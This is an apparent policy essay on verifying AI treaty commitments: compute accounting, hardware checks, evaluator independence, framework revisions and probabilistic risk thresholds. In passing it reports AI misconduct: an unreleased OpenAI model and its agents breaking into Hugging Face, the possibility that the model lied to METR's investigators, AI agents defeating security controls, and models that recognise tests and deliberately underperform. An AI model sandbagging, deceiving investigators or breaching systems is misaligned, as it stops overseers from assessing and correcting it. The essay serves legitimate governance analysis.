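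Finally, the inspector needs to know that the tested model is the one in use, since a developer could hand over a weaker one. A short "fingerprint" calculated from a model's weights changes if anyone alters them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to compare models without revealing them. A protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, runs only code that both sides have approved, and neither side sees the other's secrets. If the same weights run there during the test and afterwards, the inspector can be confident that the models match. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

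A fingerprint has limits even if the chip is secure. Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it a little further for a particular purpose, and every fine-tuned version has a new fingerprint. Requiring a full test of every version would overwhelm a treaty's inspectors, but requiring no tests would leave an obvious gap. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for removing its framework's requirement to test fine-tuned models. Better tools can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, so the fingerprint would stay the same.

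### Why training compute is easier to check

Training compute leaves physical traces because it requires chips, which inspectors can count and which come from a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start checking it immediately with visits to data centres, chip counts and security cameras, if the host country lets inspectors in.

The next step is "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check it, and the operator shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run. Suppose, using invented figures, that the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The centre can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, just enough to break the limit. If inspectors confirm that the chips spent 80% of the year on other work,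 only about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations remain, a quarter of the limit.

But four such centres would have just enough unexplained time combined. Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of distributed training a serious problem, because it could force inspectors to monitor even fairly small sites. The IAEA has the same problem with small diversions of nuclear material from many plants.

To check the register, inspectors can rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, without having to judge what any model can do. Capability has no comparable physical quantity to count, and two honest testers can get different results from the same weights. Scher and Thiergart used training compute as a proxy partly because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to say how a state would verify something better. They add that inspectors may be unable to verify many important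 properties of a model, even when they are sure they have the right model, because the science of evaluation is so young.

Governments therefore risk relying on compute because they can verify it, instead of using it only as a first filter.

### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that inspectors must confirm both that declared uses of computing power are what the operator claims and that there are no undeclared uses. Drawing on 18 expert interviews and earlier research, they propose six largely independent "layers" of verification. Each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built, and a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

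| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which models, data and code the chips ran | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Both sides must vet the devices, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
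| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to all the computing done | Probably needs separate trusted computers to rerun samples |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations of any kind, including hidden data centres | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind, without the other state's cooperation | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

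The first three layers are mostly unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around them until research and construction have progressed substantially. The layers that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

For a capability-based clause, the hardware layers could confirm that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was a good one. Baker and colleagues point out that even a verified score below the limit needs a separate analysis of whether the limit addresses the danger. Their proposals also cover only large operations that use thousands of chips for months, so a small group that retrains a published model on a few dozen chips would fall outside them.

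Verification can do harm, for instance by exposing trade secrets or concentrating power in whoever runs the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that where a device can enforce a rule as well as monitor compliance, several parties should have to approve any enforcement. This would protect states against abuse but slow the response to a real emergency.

### Staying just below the line

A developer that wants a low score can give the model poor tools, allow it little time or stop after a few attempts. To outsiders, this looks the same as honest incompetence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes early policies from three companies, all of which include evaluations meant to bring out a model's full capabilities. That promise is hard to enforce if the developer decides how much effort is enough.

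The obvious countermeasure is to set the tools, budget and number of attempts before the test, and preferably before training. However, the developer can then prepare the model for a known test, and the test becomes outdated. The body could keep some tasks secret, although developers would then have to trust that those tasks were fair. It could also use the highest score that any accredited tester obtains as the official result. A developer would then gain little from a half-hearted effort, because another tester could soon beat its score. Having more testers would lead to more false alarms, because any of them might make a mistake, so the body should repeat the test after any surprising result before acting on it.

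Testing late is another way to avoid a finding. The risk summaries that SB 53 requires, for example, are due before deployment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. The OpenAI model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was still unreleased, so a test just before release would have come too late. OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin.

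A treaty could instead require tests at fixed points in training, such as each time the compute doubles. From a starting point of 10²⁵ operations, the tests would fall at 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵, with perhaps a final one at 10²⁶. The body would learn of a dangerous ability earlier, but each test would take time and staff, and might interrupt training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much delay and extra computing a worried developer will accept. The company paused part of its training for two weeks in 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

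A developer can also keep a training run just under a compute limit. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ is legal and hardly any less dangerous. A fixed limit also allows more dangerous models as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a run of the same size a year later can produce a model that would previously have taken almost 3 × 10²⁶ operations. To hold capability steady, the limit would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two.

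For a capability test, the equivalent precaution is a safety margin. The body examines a model more closely once it reaches a score somewhat below the dangerous one, to allow for measurement error and for the better tools that customers will add after release. A wider margin flags more harmless models, which is tolerable if reaching the lower score leads only to more testing, but much less so if it blocks a release.

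### Who chooses the evaluator

An outside evaluator is a weak safeguard if the developer can pick a lenient one. Suppose three firms each have a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer can consult all three and publish only the most favorable opinion, it has a 66% chance of getting the model cleared. If a separate body assigns one firm at random, the chance is 30%.

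In its June proposal, Anthropic calls this problem "evaluator shopping". It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers in high-stakes cases. A randomly assigned evaluator may know less about the model or the type of risk than one the developer would have chosen. Random assignment also does little when only two or three organisations can do the work.

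An evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract may soften its conclusions without anyone asking it to. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two laws on AI auditing, told CalMatters that evaluators feel they "have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

Evaluators can depend on the company they are investigating, as METR did in 2026 when it investigated the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The work took six days instead of the planned two. METR also relied on an OpenAI model as its main tool, using it to read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents. Because a version of the same model had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that the model had lied to it.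 This dependence does not mean that METR got the answer wrong.

Anthropic proposes a common industry fund, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs with developers. The fund seems the most useful of these for an international body. Twenty inquiries as large as METR's would use about $8 million of computing power a year, which a small levy on developers could cover. The levy should not depend on the findings, and developers should have no say in who receives the money. The inspectors could also use another company's model to read the records, but this would expose confidential material to a competitor's system unless they ran the model on their own computers.

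The European Union has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which began work in June 2026 and can formally alert the European Commission to a specific risk from a general-purpose model. The Next Web reports that this activates the Commission's investigative powers. No more than three members may come from any one country. An international body would do well to copy that cap and to let its experts start an investigation without first winning a vote among governments. Those experts would still need their own testers and computing budget, because a developer could easily mislead them if they could only read what it sent.

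### When OpenAI changed its framework

A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, which contains that threshold.

OpenAI cited the Hugging Face breach and the preliminary findings about Astra as background to its changes. It argued in *Pacing model development* that the risks of building and testing models inside the company grow as the models become more capable. The framework would therefore need to bring together safeguards across training and deployment, and "better reflect the capabilities of future models". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that most of the framework dates from 2023, although OpenAI revised it in April 2025. The company stressed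 that the new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

These are good reasons to change the document. A framework written mainly to decide whether to release a model is a poor guide to handling a model that can cause damage during testing.

A more suspicious reading is that the company was rewriting its rules just as they began to constrain it. Constantin discussed the announcement alongside the admission that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, which weakens confidence in the company's judgement about its own models. A separate article, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

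The previous revision, from April 2025, also drew complaints. Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall to see an update. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same period, called the Critical cyber threshold extremely high and found it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI did not change its threshold to spare Astra a Critical rating. In September, it applied the existing threshold and found that Astra was Critical, without waiting for a more convenient wording. Still, OpenAI had written the threshold, decided whether Astra met it and chosen the safeguards, and it would also write the replacement threshold. A less scrupulous developer could have changed the wording first, and no outside body would have had the power to object.

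*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that an independent party assess whether a company follows its own framework. Such reviews would catch a company that ignored its threshold, but not one that lowered its standards before the review. To prevent that, the treaty body has to control the threshold itself. It could let a stricter threshold take effect at once and require outside approval for a looser one, with the old threshold still applying to any model already in training. A badly written threshold might then hold up a harmless model for several months while the body considered the change, but that delay seems acceptable if the body has a deadline for its decision.

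### What a failed test proves

Even an honestly run test with a generous budget can give a false sense of safety, because some models recognise tests and may behave differently in them. A model's failure on a test is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

Suppose an inspector initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous capability, and the test catches 95% of the models that have it. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the capability drops from 50% to about 5%. But if one in five capable models recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, the test catches only 76% of capable models, and a model that fails still has a 19% chance of having the capability. Running more attempts would barely help, because even if the test caught every capable model that didn't underperform deliberately, the chance after a failure would still be about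 17%.

The main difficulty is that no one knows what share of models would hold back. The calculation behind the 72 failures assumes that each attempt shows the model's best effort. If that assumption is wrong, the confidence interval is much too narrow, and no one could tell from the test scores.

Inspectors therefore need evidence from outside the test. Records of a model's ordinary work inside the company could show whether it does things there that it failed to do in the test. OpenAI already runs detectors on the internal activity of its most capable models and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that examine the model's actions and reasoning. A treaty could give inspectors access to such records. Developers would object, with some justification, because the records also contain customers' data and trade secrets.

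The developer's burden of proof should also include showing why its negative results are credible. But this burden could be very unfair if nobody said how much proof was enough. A regulator could block almost any model by asking for more evidence, and small developers would suffer most.

Anthropic suggests allowing the agency to act only on listed violations, which would limit that danger. One listed violation is that the evaluator lacked the time or access for a proper evaluation, and an official can establish this without deciding how dangerous the model is. Holding developers to a lower standard of proof for limited access by vetted users than for publishing the weights would also make sense, since only limited access can be reversed.

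### People who know

Employees often know things that no test reveals, such as whether their managers told them to stop testing early. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, though their value depends on how many people know of a violation. If each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 64% when 50 people know and about 10% when five do. A state running a secret project can also choose loyal staff and punish their families, so whistleblowing is likely to work better against companies than against governments.

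Whistleblower protection also depends on who qualifies. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Anthropic's proposal covers contractors as well as employees, and would ban contracts that stop people from reporting to the authorities. An international channel would also need to cover contractors, because they may run some of the tests. The risks are false accusations and leaked secrets. Baker and colleagues would limit both by keeping reports narrow in scope and out of public view.

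### California's first year of outside checking

California offers the best evidence so far of how outside checking develops in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the thinking behind the state's SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The law is partly a way to gather evidence for writing better rules later.

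So far California has mostly trusted developers' claims rather than verifying them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but the final version does not require them. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) also notes the lack of a dedicated regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that without third-party verification the state would enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but they too conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

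California has begun to regulate independent AI audits. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028, and AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. A developer that chooses to have an audit under SB 813 can cite it in court if it is later sued over harm from its AI.

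That incentive may attract careful developers but leave out those that most need checking. The same month, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons and AI agents that worked to defeat security controls. In November the resulting recommendations called for mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. These are still proposals, though the incoming governor has promised to act on them quickly.

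*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists independent monitors inside the laboratories among the proposals. They could see how staff run a test and how the model behaves between tests, which a visiting inspector cannot. But they might come to share the company's views after a year in its offices, so rotating them would be sensible.

The most useful lesson for an international body is probably that a legislature can require companies to publish documents much faster than anyone can train people to check them. SB 53 took effect in 2026, but the state does not have to certify its first verifiers until two years later. Experts are also scarce. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Strict waiting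 periods between such jobs would make evaluators more independent but even scarcer. Governments that want inspections to begin when a treaty enters into force should start funding inspectors' training during the negotiations.

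## Defining the risk by probability and size of harm

Even a perfectly verified test result does not establish how likely the model is to hurt anyone. A probability-based definition addresses this directly, but someone has to estimate the probability.

### The basic formula

The usual method starts with a list of pathways, or routes by which a model could lead to harm. For each pathway, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year (*N*), the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm if it does (*H*). They subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI, then add up the pathways:

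Added harm per year = Σ (*N* × *P* × *H* with AI − *N* × *P* × *H* without AI)

In the power-grid example, suppose that without the model, attackers would try to cause a blackout 10 times a year. Each attempt would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding and killing 60 people, so the expected harm would be 0.06 deaths a year. After the developer publishes the weights, attackers try 30 times a year and each attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of succeeding, so the expected harm is 0.36 deaths a year. The model has added 0.3 expected deaths a year and raised the yearly chance of a blackout by about 0.5 percentage points.

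Unless the baseline risk is subtracted, the developer would be held responsible for attacks that had nothing to do with its model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in their 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. They also warn against including the models competitors are expected to release in the baseline, because each company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

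### Why expected harm is not enough

A 10% chance of 500 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of 5 million deaths both come to 50 expected deaths. A limit stated only in expected deaths would treat the two risks as equal, even though a country can recover from the first disaster fairly quickly and the second would be among the worst in history.

A harm floor solves part of the problem. If the definition counts only incidents that kill at least 1,000 people, the first risk is excluded and the second counts as a 1 in 100,000 chance. But with only a floor, a disaster that kills 1,000 people would count as equally serious as one that kills 5 million, so the permitted probability also has to fall as the number of deaths rises. Regulators in several industries draw such a limit as a line on a graph, with deaths along one axis and yearly frequency along the other. The table uses invented figures to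 show two ways the line could slope.

| Deaths in one incident | Permitted yearly chance, proportional | Permitted yearly chance, stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 billion |

The proportional line keeps expected deaths at 0.1 a year, however large the disaster. The stricter line cuts the permitted chance a hundredfold whenever deaths rise tenfold. Someone who thinks a death matters equally however many others die at the same time will probably prefer the proportional line. The argument for the stricter line is that a disaster with a million deaths also wrecks the hospitals, governments and supply chains that survivors depend on, so the initial death toll understates the harm.

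The stricter line would be hard to apply, because nobody could show that an AI model adds less than 1 in 100 billion to the yearly chance of a given harm. The proportional line seems the better starting point for a treaty, and it would already close the gap in the asteroid rule, which sets separate limits for probability and size.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Some industries have used numerical limits for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would suffer such a failure about once in 20 years.

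The British nuclear regulator uses two limits for a member of the public's risk of death. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a common rule in British safety law. It must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

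These precedents show that governments can agree to put a number on acceptable risk, even the risk of death. They also show that regulators should choose that number. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the regulator, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

The precedents give much less guidance on what the number should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British body considered a yearly chance of 1 in a million acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss one set a limit 100,000 times stricter, 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have worked out systematically what level of risk the benefits justify.

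How strict a limit is also depends on what it covers. The US authorities used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same overall. For AI, a drafter has to decide whether the limit applies to one model, one developer or all models together. If governments will accept a total added chance of 1 in 1,000 a year and there are twenty dangerous models, each model's share is 1 in 20,000. Every new model makes the shares smaller, which established developers would dislike.

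The probability of harm also depends on the period it covers. Aviation measures risk per flight-hour and nuclear power per year. A twelve-month limit for AI would fit companies' budget and reporting cycles, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, and much of the harm would therefore fall outside the period. A safer measure would be the chance that a release leads to catastrophe within, say, five years.

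### A worked example for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues made the most complete public calculation for an AI model. They estimate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through its developer's servers. They start from three other researchers' estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the $500 billion among ten pathways, which the table combines into four groups.

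| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, simple malware, email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Skilled break-ins at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks through unknown flaws or through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, national-scale attacks | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
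| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Phishing for passwords shows how each pathway works. In the calculation without AI, there are 80 million attempts a year, and 10% of them succeed. Each success does $10,000 of damage, for a total of $80 billion. The AI model leads to 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and 12% of these extra attempts succeed, which adds $19.2 billion of damage.

The total then depends on how the developer releases the model. The next table shows the added annual harm, in billions of dollars, for three baseline values.

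| Release condition | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted users only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Inside the company only | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |

To keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows (1 divided by 67.9). The limit would be about 7.4% with the lowest baseline and about 0.7% with the highest. Anterola and colleagues describe such figures as targets for an audit and do not claim that any company's vetting meets them.

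Nearly all the inputs are the researchers' own starting assumptions rather than measurements. The researchers chose the figures for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion, and they have no source for how much each release condition reduces the harm. They also set the benefits to defenders at zero. If AI-assisted defence cancelled out half of the added harm from the simpler attacks, the total would drop to $43.1 billion, and if it cancelled out all of that harm, the total would drop to $18.25 billion.

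The conclusion about public access holds under most of these changes. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound on the harm. Even from that baseline, the added harm would be about $2.3 billion, which is still above a $1 billion limit. But if the estimated harm exceeds the limit under almost every assumption, the limit is not much use for telling models apart. By the same calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack on a corporate network would still add about $49.9 billion in harm, so the limit would have ruled out public access to models much weaker than Mythos Preview.

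The result depends as much on how the calculation is structured as on the numbers used. The calculation applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts that AI makes possible. It assumes that existing criminals succeed as often as before, although they could presumably use the model too. If it applied the higher rates to all attempts in the first six pathways, the added harm would be about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion. Neither version is obviously wrong, so a developer could defend whichever it preferred.

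A more serious problem with defining catastrophe this way is that the $1 billion figure, which comes from California's SB 53, refers to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference point. The theft of millions of passwords is a serious social problem, but not a catastrophe in the sense a treaty needs.

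Their figures are enough to answer the narrower question. A single successful attack costs more than $1 billion in only two of the ten pathways: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and a national-scale attack, at $10 billion. The model adds about 0.0026 such attacks a year, a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 380. That figure is low because of an assumption that the newcomers AI attracts to these attacks almost always fail. If they succeeded as often as existing attackers (10% of the time in this calculation), the added chance would be about 1 in 7, but the yearly total would rise by less than 1%, from $67.9 billion to $68.5 billion.

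So the assumption that most affects the chance of catastrophe has almost no effect on expected harm. A probability-based definition should be based on the chance that a single incident, or a connected series of incidents, causes harm above the floor. Total yearly harm can be used for other purposes.

### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons but stopped before the final step. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for researchers to observe how often people attempt them, how often an attempt would succeed, or how many people would die. Experts can give opinions on all three, but nobody can check them against events, whereas cybercrime is so common that a badly wrong estimate should eventually conflict with the data.

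AI most directly affects the chance that an attack succeeds. An attacker has to complete several stages in a row, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are four stages with chances of 20%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If a model makes the first stage certain by supplying all the necessary information, the chance rises to 1 in 2,000. If it also doubles the chances at the other three, which depend on practical skill and materials, the chance rises to 1 in 250. A test of knowledge alone would not distinguish between the last two cases.

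Some stages may also have several possible routes. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%, so a calculation that includes only one of them understates the risk. Experts disagree about how far one route can replace another.

The best available evidence comes from trials comparing people who have a model with people who don't. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 improved scores on written protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just under the company's preset warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

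Even a precise ratio would not be enough, because doubling a 1 in 100 chance adds 1 in 100, while doubling a 1 in a million chance adds only 1 in a million, and nobody knows which baseline is closer to the truth. Anterola and colleagues were right to leave the number out. For now, a treaty that relied only on probability would have no number to apply to biology.

### Two ways to build a risk model

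A workshop of 22 experts, which Jackson and colleagues reported on in September 2026, compared the two leading methods for producing these estimates. The first, by Murray and colleagues, has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into a chain of events.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, using historical data where possible.
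4. Choose indicators of what the AI can do, such as scores on particular tests.
5. Ask experts how those scores change each number in the chain.
6. Combine the answers into an overall estimate with a range of uncertainty.

In the last step, a computer draws thousands of possible values for each number and calculates the result each time. If 5% of the results exceed the limit, assessors can report a 5% chance that the risk is too high. This estimate is more informative than a single figure, but it depends on the experts' ranges being about right.

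The alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which factors influence others. Each factor has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. The network can show, for example, that a utility's defences affect both the chance of a break-in and the chance of a blackout. Assessors can update the whole network when new evidence arrives.

Links between a model's abilities can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose an attack has five steps and a model has a 50% chance of being able to help with each. If the five abilities are independent, the chance that it can help with all of them is about 3%. If a model that can help with one step can always help with the others, the chance is 50%. Jackson and colleagues think that AI capabilities probably do rise together, but most current risk models treat them as independent.

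In a Bayesian network, a factor with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which experts would have to guess. A standard network also cannot represent a loop, such as attackers and defenders changing tactics in response to each other. For a treaty, the six-step method is probably easier to audit, because an outsider can follow one scenario from beginning to end, but the network is better for deciding which defences would help.

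Both methods leave out scenarios that nobody thought of, so the workshop suggested that many present estimates may be lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can show that a model exceeds a safety limit, but showing that the model is within the limit requires an upper bound. For example, if the limit is 1 in 10,000, a lower bound of 1 in a million does not show that the model meets it, because the actual risk could be much higher.

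One response is to ask for less precise estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as factors of ten, when there is little historical data. An assessor would, for example, put a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and record the evidence and assumptions behind that choice. A treaty could then treat a model as exceeding the limit if the top of its band does. This rule would produce more false alarms, but it would also give developers a reason to gather evidence that narrows the band.

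The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows even more freedom. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a company may express its risk estimate as a score, a grid, a probability distribution or in words such as "moderate". They rightly warn that numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. But readers can't tell from words alone whether two companies mean the same thing, so an international body should require at least a numerical range.

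### What companies say they will accept

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review of twelve companies' frameworks, found no probabilities attached to specific risks and scored every company below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate.

A few companies' frameworks state an amount of harm but no probability. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It doesn't say whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such harm or only a 1 in a million chance. Hardly any of the companies reported asking outsiders what level of risk would be acceptable.

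The review scored written commitments, so it may have missed numbers that companies use internally but do not publish. Companies also have good reason to hesitate before publishing one. A company that said it would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing thousands of people would get terrible press, even if its competitors were quietly accepting a higher risk. That is an argument for governments to set one limit for all companies.

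### How far forecasts disagree

Some researchers have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by asking people instead of building models. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists in various global risks and for "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but the gap barely narrowed.

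In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. They gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A separate group, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so at least some of these answers must reflect the wording of the question. The survey also predates the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, and opinions have probably changed since.

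If a treaty set its limit at a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, the specialists' median would exceed it and the superforecasters' would not. This disagreement matters less when the forecasts are compared with the limits in other industries. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 50 times the chance that the British body considered acceptable for an accident that would kill 1,000 people, let alone everyone. Even the lower forecast gives governments good reason to take the danger seriously.

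However, these forecasts cannot serve as a trigger because they cover all AI over many decades. An official cannot use them to tell whether a particular model released next month would add a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. A forecast could serve as a trigger only if forecasters were asked about a specific model, harm and deadline.

### When the harm seems infinite

Extinction creates a difficulty for the formula. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero gives infinity, so every model, and nearly everything else people do, would exceed every limit.

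The formula could not even justify caution. An advanced model might prevent an extinction, for instance by helping to stop a pandemic, so forbidding it also has some tiny chance of infinite harm. The expected harm is then infinite whether the model is allowed or forbidden, so the formula cannot rank the two choices.

Treating the harm as finite avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on whom one counts. A 1 in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive comes to 8 expected deaths. Including 100 trillion people who might otherwise live in the future raises the expected loss to about 100,000 lives. Governments are unlikely to agree on how many future people to include, and a definition that required them to would probably never take effect.

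*Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests using the British rule that risk be made as low as reasonably practicable. This helps in practice because it requires developers to consider what more they could do, rather than to eliminate all risk. But the problem partly remains, because a developer may skip a safety measure only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit.

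A simpler approach would be to leave extinction out of the multiplication of probability by harm. A treaty could set a separate limit on the probability of extinction, and apply it only where assessors can describe a pathway and give some evidence for each step. This condition would stop someone from blocking a model by imagining a far-fetched disaster. It would also miss dangers that nobody can yet describe, which is a real drawback with a technology this new.

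The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and people routinely insure against smaller risks, so worrying about AI does not require infinite values or minute probabilities.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can check much of a risk estimate, including the arithmetic, the sources, whether the experts were independent and whether the developer included the obvious pathways. The auditor can also measure some inputs. For example, if a developer claims that its vetting keeps out 99% of criminals, the auditor can send test applicants with false identities and count how many get in.

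Nobody can observe the final probability, however. Suppose one team estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000. The chance of thirty years without a catastrophe would be about 97% if the first team were right and 99.7% if the second were, so thirty such years would give governments almost no evidence about which team to believe. Jackson and colleagues note that the estimates are supposed to help people avoid waiting for the events that would settle the question.

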